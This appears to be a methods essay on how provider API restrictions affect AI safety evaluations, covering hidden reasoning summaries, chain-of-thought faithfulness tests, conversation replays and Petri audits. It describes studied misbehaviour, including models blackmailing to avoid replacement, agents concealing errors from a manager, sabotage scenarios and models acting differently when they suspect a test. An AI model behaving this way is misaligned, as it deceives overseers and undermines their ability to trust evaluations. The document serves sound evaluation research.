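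Effort affects more than reasoning. At lower levels Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls, and Haiku 5.5 becomes more likely to skip a check or stop early in long agent tasks. If the model deletes a file at low effort without checking whether anyone needs it, the cause may be shorter reasoning or a general tendency to save tokens. Sweeping effort levels on single questions with short, fixed answers avoids most of this problem.

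Effort settings work differently on different models. Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a script that omits the setting runs the newer model one level lower. Anthropic finds that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest levels. Researchers comparing the two models should set the effort explicitly and report how many tokens each one used.

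OpenAI returns the number of reasoning tokens with each response. For Claude, researchers can estimate it by subtracting the length of the visible reply from the number of billed output tokens. A correlation between these counts and deception wouldn't show that reasoning affects deception, because the model itself sets the length of its reasoning for each request, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains. Difficult prompts could produce both longer reasoning and more deception, even if reasoning had no effect on deception. Comparing replies with and without thinking has the same flaw, since Claude can skip thinking on simple requests. Researchers do control the effort level, so they can validly compare levels on the same prompts and use the token counts to measure how much extra reasoning each level produced.

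Several models, including Opus 5.5 and some of the GPT-6 models, now let a researcher change the effort level partway through a conversation, which makes a more precise experiment possible. An agent could work at low effort until it finds a chance to cheat, then make that one decision at either low or high effort. On OpenAI's API, responses still report the original setting after such a change, so the researcher has to record the new level separately.

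### Reading the reasoning

Evaluators read reasoning partly to detect test awareness. A model that writes "this looks like an evaluation" and then behaves well may behave worse in a situation it does not identify as a test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use if such remarks appear in 40 per cent of runs than if they appear in 1 per cent.

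Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic returned a summary and told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. No setting on the current API returns the raw text. On Opus 4.7 and later models, the thinking block is empty unless researchers request the summary.

OpenAI's summaries are also optional, and an organisation may have to verify its identity before it can use them. Microsoft warns that its Azure service does not produce a summary for every request, even with the option on. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the Gemini API always returns an encrypted signature of the reasoning, but the summary can be empty, for example because the model reasoned too little. Summaries are therefore not missing at random, and if a researcher excludes runs without summaries, the remaining runs may be the ones with the most reasoning.

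Researchers should not treat an empty reasoning block as evidence that a run had no test awareness. The mistake is easy to make because the documentation conflicts. OpenRouter lists the default on Fable 5.1 as "summarized", while Anthropic lists it as "omitted". Researchers should set the option explicitly and check that the response contains reasoning text.

On Claude, a different model writes the summary. It is supposed to preserve the key ideas, but one remark about a possible test in 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a spreadsheet might not qualify as a key idea. Let t be the true share of runs in which the reasoning mentions a test, s the share of those mentions that reach the summary, and f the share of other runs in which the summary wrongly includes one. The researcher then observes

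observed rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

If t is 20 per cent, s is 50 per cent and f is zero, the observed rate is 10 per cent. This undercount would do little harm to a comparison between two conditions if s were the same in both. But suppose a researcher compares a short artificial scenario with a long realistic one, and the reasoning mentions a test in 20 per cent of runs in each. If summaries keep 80 per cent of the mentions in the short scenario and 40 per cent in the long one, the observed rates are 16 and 8 per cent. The researcher would wrongly conclude that realism halved test awareness.

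Nobody outside the company can measure s, because that requires the raw text. Researchers could summarise the reasoning of an open-weight model and count what gets lost, but their summariser may not behave like Anthropic's. A clear mention in a summary is still fairly good evidence that the model considered whether it was being tested, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it did not.

Researchers have also lost some text that they could once read directly. An agent often writes short notes between tool calls, such as what it has just found and what it will do next. On Opus 5.5 these notes arrive inside thinking blocks, which are empty by default. If the researcher requests summaries, the notes are summarised too and look exactly like summaries of reasoning. Notes and reasoning are different evidence, because the model writes the notes for the person watching, and a model that planned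 to deceive that person would have good reason to leave the plan out of them. A beta setting, "updates", returns the notes without the reasoning, so the researcher at least knows which kind of text it is.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply is an unreliable alternative. On Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable models, the API may refuse such a request under the category "reasoning_extraction". It returns the refusal as a technically successful response, so a program that looks only for an admission of test awareness could record it as a "no". If the researcher has turned on automatic fallback, a different Claude model may answer instead. Researchers can still ask a model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test, but the answer is a self-report, and a model that had hidden its suspicion could also deny it.

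### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Even the full text would not show whether the model used its reasoning to reach its answer. It may have settled on the answer at once and written a justification afterwards. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of them at Anthropic, designed a truncation test to check for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

The researchers gave a large language model multiple-choice questions and had it reason step by step in its visible reply. They then asked for the single most likely answer and prefilled the reply up to an opening bracket, so that the next token had to be a letter. They asked again with none of the reasoning, with only its first sentence, with the first two, and so on to the end. At each point they recorded how often the answer matched the one the model gave after its complete reasoning.

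If the answers match from the start, the reasoning made no difference to them. Two invented tasks show the pattern:

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers, difficult algebra | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Matching answers, easy facts | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarised each curve by the area above it, which is the average share of answers that do not match. In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.30 for the algebra and 0.02 for the facts. Their real results ranged from 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, to 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions.

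They also replaced a sentence of the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, they replaced all of the reasoning with dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation from a longer text could not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning did not remove its benefit either, which is evidence against information being hidden in the exact wording. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning.

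Reasoning can be honest even when the area is small, because a model that already knows a simple fact can still give a true account of why it is correct. A large area shows that the answer depends on the reasoning text, which could still leave out something that influenced the model.

To run this test, a researcher must read the reasoning, put a shortened version back and get an answer before the model reasons again. The APIs now block each of these steps. Claude's API ignores any text a user writes into an empty thinking block, and it requires the thinking blocks in the latest assistant message to be exactly as the model generated them. A limit on output tokens cuts the reasoning short, but OpenAI warns that the response can then end before the model has written any visible answer. If the researcher instead pastes shortened reasoning into an ordinary message, a model that always thinks can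 work out the missing steps in its hidden reasoning before it replies.

Researchers can still run a version of the experiment on models that let them turn thinking off, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 5.5. The researcher asks for step-by-step working in the visible reply, cuts it short, inserts the shortened text as an earlier assistant turn, and requests the answer as a structured output. Lanham and colleagues also asked for the answer in a new user message, so only the final prefill is missing. Opus 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 are better choices than Opus 5 because Anthropic does not list them among the models that refuse to reproduce their reasoning. But this version measures whether the answer depends on working that the model wrote for a reader, with thinking off. The model could rely more or less on the hidden reasoning it produces in normal use.

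On open-weight models, researchers can run the original test and have improved on it. Cutting the text forces an answer at a point where the model would not have stopped. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead let the model carry on. For each sentence in a piece of mathematical reasoning, they generated 100 continuations and compared the final answers the model reached after writing that sentence with those it reached after writing something different. Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step affected the answer most, often more than the calculations did. The method takes a lot of computation, since 150 sentences of reasoning require 15,000 continuations.

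*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Before the blackmail, models sometimes wrote that they needed to preserve themselves. When the researchers resampled those sentences, the rate of blackmail changed little, so the stated motive probably did not drive the behaviour, although an evaluator who only read the reasoning would probably have concluded that it did.

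Macar and colleagues also found that sentences they wrote and inserted into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with sentences resampled from the model itself. Inserted text may not fit what the model would have written, and Wang and colleagues found that some models can tell when planted reasoning is not their own. If a sentence is deleted instead, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared.

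If a provider reopened its thinking blocks only for hand-written edits, researchers could run only a fairly poor version of the experiment. The better version requires resuming the model's own reasoning from any sentence, which no current closed API allows. Results from open-weight models can show that a stated motive sometimes has little influence on behavior, but not how often this is true of Claude or GPT models, particularly since Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks and model sizes.

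### Replaying a conversation with one change

Suppose an agent is working through a company's accounts and, at step 30, hides an error from its manager. Its system prompt said that nobody reviews its logs. To test whether this mattered, a researcher would replay the first 29 steps with the prompt changed to say that someone reviews the logs weekly. Everything else would stay the same, including the agent's earlier reasoning.

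Anthropic now ties each thinking block on its newest models to everything that came before it. If the researcher changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, every later thinking block fails a check. Anthropic applies this rule by model and by the age of the account:

| Model | Account older than 31 August 2026 | Newer account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No check by default | Error |
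| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Error | Error |

An established laboratory can therefore run the accounting experiment on Opus 5.5, while a group with a newer account gets an error from the same code. The newer group can tell the API to drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error. The model then continues without its earlier reasoning, and the API can list the blocks it dropped.

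On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI's API removes the affected reasoning and lets the request continue. The response gives the reason in its "input_transformations" field, but a researcher who doesn't read that field may never notice the removal. The API can remove reasoning even from an unchanged history if the researcher labels each run with a new safety identifier, a code OpenAI uses to identify the end user who sent the request.

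Dropped reasoning can ruin a comparison if it affects only one condition. Suppose that the true rates at which the agent hides the error are these:

| | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the logs (original) | 30% | 22% |
| Someone reviews the logs weekly (edited) | Not measurable | 19% |

If a researcher replays the original history intact but the edited one with its reasoning blocks dropped, the concealment rates are 30 and 19 per cent, and the researcher would report that reviews reduce concealment by 11 points. Eight of those points come from the missing reasoning. With the reasoning missing from both histories, the rates are 22 and 19 per cent, which is the proper comparison. The researcher can make it by harmlessly changing the start of the original prompt, so that the API drops the same blocks there too.

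This gives a valid estimate for an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning. That agent must work out again why it took the previous 29 steps, and it may notice the error afresh or miss it. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can considerably increase output tokens, which suggests that models redo some of the work.

The old method also had a flaw. If the original reasoning contained the sentence "nobody checks these logs", the agent would read it alongside a prompt that now contradicted it. A replay that kept the reasoning intact therefore measured how the agent handled the contradiction as well as how it responded to being reviewed.

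Researchers can avoid both problems by placing the change after the last piece of reasoning they want to keep. They could stop the agent at step 29 and add a system message that announces weekly reviews in one condition and a neutral message in the other. All the earlier blocks remain valid. They could also change the result of the latest tool call, which the agent has not yet reasoned about, and let the agent generate every later step. These designs measure the effect of learning something at that moment, but not what the agent would have done if it had known from the beginning. Testing that would require new runs from step 1, and many more of them, because new runs also differ by chance.

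OpenAI's API allows slightly more editing. On GPT-6.2, the API removes later reasoning when an earlier message is rewritten, but deleting a whole message does not by itself have this effect. A researcher could therefore put the statement about reviews in its own message, run the agent, then delete that message and replay the rest. GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.1 Sol also have a setting that controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. An evaluator can change this setting while keeping the visible conversation the same, to test whether a plan formed in hidden reasoning affects what the model does later.

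Researchers who write conversation histories by hand face a different obstacle on Gemini. Since Gemini 3, Google has required programs to send back the encrypted signatures of the model's reasoning, as Basu Mallick and Schmid announced. Hand-written histories have no genuine signatures, and at the "minimal" thinking level, Google Cloud returns an error if signatures are missing.

The locks also make it harder to compare models and to repeat published work. On Anthropic's API, Fable 5.2 can read thinking blocks from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 cannot read those from Fable 5.2. If a researcher gives both models the same Fable 5.2 history, only Fable 5.2 receives the earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning for both makes the comparison fairer. On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, blocks also work only in the account that created them or in a linked one. If a second laboratory replays a published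 transcript, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, so the laboratory could report a failed replication after running a different experiment.

### The case for hiding reasoning

Providers justify these restrictions mainly by the risk of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, especially its reasoning. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but says that a user could trick Claude into revealing it in readable form by changing earlier parts of a conversation. It describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and says that models trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It restricted new accounts first because it found the most abuse there. OpenAI also says that it removes reasoning to protect against distillation.

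Anthropic says it also ties blocks to accounts to protect privacy, because a leaked transcript could otherwise expose personal information in the hidden reasoning.

OpenAI made a different argument in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), when it introduced o1. If users could read the raw reasoning, the company would be under pressure to train it to look acceptable, and the model might then learn to keep its real plans out of the text. Hiding the reasoning meant OpenAI could avoid training it and monitor it internally. OpenAI also acknowledged competitive advantage as a reason.

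Researchers have good reason to protect reasoning from that kind of training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning gives a rare chance to catch a model's intention to misbehave, and that developers could easily lose that chance. This is a reason not to show raw reasoning to the public, but developers could still show it to a few evaluators whose findings they agree not to use in training.

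Preventing distillation is also a weaker reason to withhold reasoning from evaluators than from the public. A competitor needs reasoning on a wide range of tasks, while a study of test awareness might need only 2,000 transcripts from one set of scenarios. A provider could limit how much reasoning it shares and keep track of who receives it. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses, but the alternatives it offers, such as dropping the reasoning blocks or adding new messages, mostly suit software products. None of them lets a researcher keep the reasoning and change what came before it.

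Providers could make some measurements without releasing the raw reasoning. An evaluator could supply the scenarios and a written definition of test awareness, and the provider could run a grading model on the raw reasoning and return only a yes or no for each run. The provider could also publish how often its summaries omit remarks about being tested, which would give outsiders the missing s in the formula. Evaluators would still have to trust the provider's grading, but they could compare conditions without the errors that summaries introduce, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from the answers.

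## How evaluators rewrote their protocols

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, dropped eight of their tests because none of their four main target models accepted prefills. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model holds a test conversation with a target model. The auditor invents a scenario from a short written instruction, called a seed, then plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. A third model scores the finished transcript.

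The researchers started with the 181 seeds that came with Petri 2.0. Of these, 23 mention prefilling, and they judged that eight depend on it. They removed those eight and another 24 for other reasons, such as needing the auditor to rewind the conversation and try again. That left 149 seeds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They kept the eight for Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepts prefills and which they used in a side experiment.

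In one of the eight, the auditor asks the target to write its thoughts between tags, then prefills each thought with an unfinished sentence such as "To achieve my long-term goals most effectively, I". The test is whether the model finishes the sentence with a plan to gain power. Without a prefill, the model could deny having long-term goals. On the newest Claude models, the API may also reject the request to write out thoughts. Three of the study's 12 coding scenarios also have the target reason in tags, so that restriction could affect tests that never used a prefill.

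### Replacing logprobs and readable reasoning

Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted to make Petri's scenarios harder to distinguish from real use. In their main method, the auditor drafts its next message, a copy of the target suggests how to make it more realistic, and the auditor revises it. To choose between drafts, the researchers originally had the copy label each one A for audit or D for deployment, then used the logprobs of the two letters to keep the draft with the highest implied probability of D. In the version they came to prefer, the copy reads two drafts and picks the one that looks more like real use.

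They compared the two versions on Sonnet 4.6, along with a third in which the copy writes down a probability. They measured realism by asking the target to rank pairs of transcripts, each with one from an audit and one from real use. Without any refinement, the target ranked the audit as more realistic in 12 per cent of pairs. The figure rose to 29 per cent with logprobs, 30 per cent with pairwise choice and 37 per cent with written probabilities.

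Losing logprobs therefore did little harm to this experiment. It only had to rank drafts, and a direct choice between two drafts does that about as well as a probability. An experiment that has to estimate the probability of a rare answer could not make the same substitution. The public Claude API returns no logprobs, so outside groups cannot repeat the original version on these models. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which provided most of the computing, and the team probably had access that the public lacks.

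The ranking task also helped with hidden reasoning, because ranking two transcripts doesn't require access to the reasoning. The researchers had wanted to count how often a target wrote that it suspected a test, but the amount of readable text varied between models. Sonnet 4.6 transcripts always contained readable reasoning and Opus 4.8 transcripts contained summaries, while those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes contained neither.

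GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned a test, yet before any refinement it ranked the audit as the less realistic transcript in about 99 per cent of pairs. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the rate of such mentions as a lower bound on test awareness and the ranking result as closer to an upper bound, because a model that can pick out a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. An evaluator who only counted written suspicions could have concluded that GPT-5.5 found the scenarios convincing.

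### What dropping tests does to a score

Eight tests out of 157 can change an average only slightly. If the 149 remaining tests have an average score of m and the eight have an average of d, then

average of all 157 − average of the 149 = (8/157) × (d − m)

On a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means worse behaviour, the difference cannot exceed 5.1 points. But even a small shift can create a false trend. Suppose an older model scores 21 on the 149 tests and 60 on the eight, for an overall average of 23. A new model, which can take only the 149, also scores 21. A reader who compares 23 with 21 would see an improvement, although the two models did equally well on the tests they share. The error will probably tend to make newer models look better than they are, since test writers are likely to use prefills where they expect a model not to misbehave without one.

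The effect on a single subject can be much larger. If six of a benchmark's ten power-seeking tests needed a prefill, dropping them would barely change the overall average but would remove more than half of the evidence about power-seeking. A summary that still listed power-seeking as covered would be misleading.

Anyone can repair the comparison with the older model by recalculating its average on the shared tests, if its results are available test by test. Ahlqvist and colleagues list the numbers of the seeds they excluded, so other teams can match their set. When the scoring model refused to score a transcript under one method, they likewise excluded that seed from every method in the comparison. But their Haiku 4.5 results include the prefill-dependent seeds, so those averages cover slightly different tests from the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 averages in the same experiment.

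The 15 seeds that mention prefilling without depending on it are harder to correct for. An auditor with a prefill tool can follow the suggestion to prefill on Haiku 4.5 but has to find another approach on Opus 4.8, so the two models take different tests even though the seed's number and wording are the same.

### Changes to Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the Petri tool with 111 seeds. An early version let the auditor prefill by default, according to Anthropic's *Auditor Tools*. For version 2.0, Anthropic revised the seeds and added a filter for unrealistic messages. Anthropic later handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. In version 3, the auditor can prefill only if the researcher turns the option on, because many frontier models no longer allow prefilling, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*.

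Haiku 4.5 accepts prefills, but version 3 of Petri would test it without them by default, whereas the early version would use them. To reproduce an old result, a researcher has to turn prefilling back on and use the old seeds.

Meridian Labs also changed how Petri handles failures. If the target's API returns an error, the auditor now receives it and can try something else. This lets the run continue, but if the auditor attempts a prefill, gets an error and sends an ordinary message instead, the test has changed partway through. If the scoring model refuses to score a transcript, Petri now records a missing score instead of crashing.

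The scoring model also rates the audit, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* advises researchers to check these ratings before they trust the target's scores. The ratings could also help researchers find seeds that no longer work without a prefill. If a seed gets normal ratings on Haiku 4.5 but repeatedly fails on Opus 5.5, the cause may be the missing control rather than the target's good behaviour.

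### How Inspect handles unsupported settings

Petri 3 runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) framework that Wang and colleagues also used. Inspect gives researchers one set of options for many companies' models and translates them for each API. What happens to an unsupported option depends on the model, as UK AISI's *Reasoning* and UK AISI's *Model Providers* explain:

| Setting requested | Model | Result |
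|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top_p or logprobs | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Inspect removes the setting and logs a warning |
| Temperature, top_p or top_k | Claude models | Inspect removes the setting and logs a warning |
| Exact reasoning budget | Claude Opus 4.7 and later | Error |
| Reasoning effort "none" | Claude Opus 5.5 | The model reasons anyway |
| Reasoning effort "none" | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No reasoning at the start, but notes between tool calls |
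| Reasoning effort "minimal" | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon | Inspect sends "low" and logs a warning |

The change in the second row is broader than Anthropic's earlier restrictions, which applied to one model at a time and did not affect Haiku 4.5. On 21 October 2026, according to its *Release notes*, Anthropic released a new version of its API, which new editions of its software libraries use by default. The new version rejects all three sampling parameters, so Inspect no longer passes them to any Claude model. A researcher who runs a temperature sweep on Haiku 4.5 through Inspect now gets the default temperature every time, with only a warning in the log.

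Sending requests directly with the older API version may still work. Anthropic has promised to preserve existing input parameters within a version, but warns that new users may not have access to old versions. An established laboratory might be able to run an experiment that a new one cannot, as with locked reasoning.

Inspect's translation also makes it harder to compare model generations. Older Claude models have no native effort setting, so Inspect converts effort into a token budget of 10,000 tokens for "medium" and 16,000 for "high". "High" therefore limits reasoning on Haiku 4.5, while on Haiku 5.5 it sets a general tendency to do more work. A report that lists only "high" for both models hides this difference. Even when the API accepts an effort setting, the model may not reason. UK AISI notes that effort is a ceiling for the GPT-5.6 models, which may skip reasoning on prompts that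 are easy for them.

OpenAI's newer API can label assistant messages as commentary or as final answers. Inspect preserves the labels on the model's own messages, but it adds them to messages from elsewhere only if the researcher turns on an option. An inserted turn may therefore lack a label that the model's own turns have. UK AISI's documentation gives no evidence that models notice this, but Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 picked up on stray tags in a similar way, so a careful researcher would turn the option on.

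### Software between the researcher and the model

Other software handles the same settings differently. OpenRouter ignores any temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 5. On Amazon Bedrock, setting a temperature for Opus 4.7 caused an error for a user of the code editor Cursor, who reported it in a post titled *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

The same service can also change over time. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and later models. Since then, it has passed the setting on to Anthropic. A researcher who ran the same script in May and July could attribute a difference in behaviour to a model update when the second run had used a different effort level.

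The most serious change for prefill research comes from Agno, a framework for building agents. When Claude's API rejects a prefill, it returns the error "The conversation must end with a user message," which a user quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announced that the framework would automatically append a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model does not accept prefills.

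This repair is sensible for a product, but in an experiment it turns a prefill into an inserted turn without any change to the researcher's code. Because the request succeeds, a researcher who does not first test a harmless prefill could publish a prefill-attack rate for Opus 4.6 even though the model never received a prefill.

Automatic fallback sends a declined request to a second Claude model, so it can change the model being tested as well as the method. A study of refusals should leave it off. Inspect uses fallback only if the researcher has listed a second model, and records when it happens. Fallback works only on Anthropic's own API, so the same script would return the refusal on Bedrock.

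### Four responses to a lost control

A test result depends on the model, the set of tests and the method of bringing out the behaviour. Evaluators have responded to lost controls in four ways, and each one keeps some of these and gives up something else:

| Response | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use another control | The model and the subject of the test | The original method |
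| Drop the test | The model, and the method for the other tests | Coverage |
| Test an older or open-weight model | The method and the tests | Direct evidence about the new model |
| Obtain special access | All three, if the access is broad enough | The ability of other researchers to check the result |

Replacing a lost control with another works well when the original was just a convenient way to get an answer, as in the choice between drafts. It works badly when the experiment relied on forcing the model's first words, as Li and colleagues found with their inserted admission. When a substitute finds no sign of a behaviour, the method may have failed to detect it, so evaluators should first test the substitute on a model known to have that behaviour.

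Dropping a test is better than running a broken version, provided the report counts it as untested. If a program treats an API error as "no harmful behaviour observed", each lost test becomes a pass and the new model looks safer. If eight of 157 tests return errors and 15 of the rest reveal a problem, the correct failure rate is 15 in 149, or 10.1 per cent. Counting the errors as passes gives 9.6 per cent. With 60 errors and the same 15 failures, the correct rate would be 15.5 per cent, but counting the errors as passes would still give 9.6 per cent.

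Evaluators can switch to an older or open-weight model to answer questions about methods, such as whether prefills reveal more than inserted turns do. They can learn little about a particular new model this way, because the results of Brůna and colleagues varied widely between models.

### What special access provides

The fourth response covers several arrangements that give researchers very different things. Access to retired models through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program can let them rerun an old experiment or run one side of a comparison, but it does not let them prefill Opus 5.5's responses.

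Developers can test their newest models, but they also choose the scenarios and decide what to publish. Outside organisations with early access, such as those that tested Claude Mythos Preview, are more independent.

An evaluator who works inside a laboratory could in principle use any tool that the developer's staff use, but without an agreement that specifies this access, they might have only the same restricted API as everyone else. To make the lost experiments possible again, the agreement would have to state whether the evaluator may prefill the visible reply, the reasoning or both, whether they may read raw reasoning or only summaries, and whether they may turn off the filters around the model. It would also have to state what they may publish without the developer's approval.

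Ahlqvist and colleagues show one way to limit the disadvantage to other researchers. Their team included staff from UK AISI and from Anthropic, whose models they were testing, and they declared both the employment and the funding. They also released their code, prompts and seed lists, and their recommended version of the method needs no logprobs. Other groups can therefore repeat most of the work on the public API.

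### A bridging study worked through

In this invented bridging study, an evaluator has 200 scenarios that tempt a model to sabotage its work. An older model supports both prefills and inserted turns, and the new one supports only inserted turns:

| | Prefill | Inserted turn |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| New model | Not possible | 6 of 200 (3%) |

On the older model, the prefill produces 8 points more sabotage. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is

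√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/200) = 0.036

which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 15 points. The methods probably do differ, but the evaluator has only a rough idea of how much.

Without the bridging study, the evaluator might compare the old published figure of 20 per cent with the new 3 per cent and report a fall of 17 points, 8 of which come from the change of method. The fair comparison is between 12 and 3 per cent, because both figures come from inserted turns. The fall is then 9 points, with an interval of about 4 to 14, so the new model sabotages its work less often under this method.

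The study contains no evidence for choosing between two estimates of what a prefill would have done to the new model. On the older model, the prefilled rate was 1.67 times the rate without a prefill, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the ratio were the same for the new model, a prefill would raise its rate from 3 to 5 per cent, but if the difference were the same, the rate would rise to 11 per cent.

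Even if the ratio were constant, the small counts would give the 5 per cent estimate a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 12 per cent. The ratio could also easily change, for example if the new model recognises inserted text more often. The evaluator should publish the 3 per cent figure with the name of the method and leave the prefilled rate blank.

The evaluator can get a more precise result from the same number of runs by using each scenario once with each method and analysing the results in pairs. Suppose 18 scenarios lead to sabotage under both methods, 22 only with a prefill and 6 only with an inserted turn. The totals are still 40 and 24, but because many scenarios give the same result either way, the interval for the difference narrows to about 3 to 13 points. The evaluator can also use the 22 prefill-only scenarios to see which parts of the test the new method misses.

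Repeating the bridge on several older models would show whether the ratio is stable. Ratios of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 on three models would make 5 per cent a reasonable guess for the new one, but ratios of 1.1, 1.7 and 4 would not justify any conversion. Better still, a developer could run the 200 prefilled scenarios once on its latest model, which would replace the guess with a measurement. Outsiders could then use inserted turns for later checks.

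A real study of this kind could cost less than $500. Petri 3 can run with prefilling on or off, and Haiku 4.5 accepts prefills. Ahlqvist and colleagues spent between about $0.80 and $1.50 on an ordinary audit, so at their prices that budget would cover running 157 seeds once in each mode. The study would show how much Petri's change of default affects its scores, at least on one small model.

### What a report should record

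Readers can only make these comparisons if the report gives enough detail about how each test ran. This is an invented record for a test of Claude Opus 5.5:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | Anthropic's own API, version 2026-10-21 |
| Software | Version numbers of Inspect and Petri; prefilling off; fallback off |
| Dates | 2 to 5 November 2026 |
| Settings sent | Temperature 0, reasoning effort "none" |
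| Settings accepted | Neither; default temperature, and reasoning at medium effort |
| Exclusions | 8 of 157 tests not run because they need a prefill, listed by number |

The settings sent and the settings accepted need separate entries because they can differ on every point. In this example, a methods section copied from the researcher's script would describe greedy sampling without reasoning, but the model sampled at the default temperature and reasoned before each answer. To fill in the second entry, the researcher has to read the warnings in the log, inspect the raw requests and look for reasoning tokens in the replies. If a service may ignore a setting without warning, the researcher has to test the output to find out whether the setting took effect.

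The endpoint entry should name any service between the researcher and the provider, since OpenRouter and Bedrock treat the same temperature differently. The dates matter even when the script hasn't changed, as OpenRouter's June update shows. Researchers should also state settings they left at the default, because defaults vary. Inspect's documentation lists the default reasoning effort as "medium" for GPT-6 Astra and "minimal" for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Ahlqvist and colleagues avoided this problem by setting every target to medium effort unless they stated otherwise.

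They also stored separate copies of their exact prompts and seed lists, because Petri keeps changing. They warn that the closed models they tested may also change or disappear, and then no one could repeat the experiment, even with a complete record. A later researcher could still use the record to work out which differences between two studies come from the method.

Evaluators need to give a reason for each test they exclude. An evaluator might lose eight tests because the API rejects prefills, three because a safety filter blocks the scenario, and two because the scoring model refuses to grade the transcript. All 13 are missing from the average, but the remedies differ. A different scoring model might recover the two ungraded tests, and the three blocked scenarios may need new wording. The eight tests that need prefills should go to anyone who has special access.
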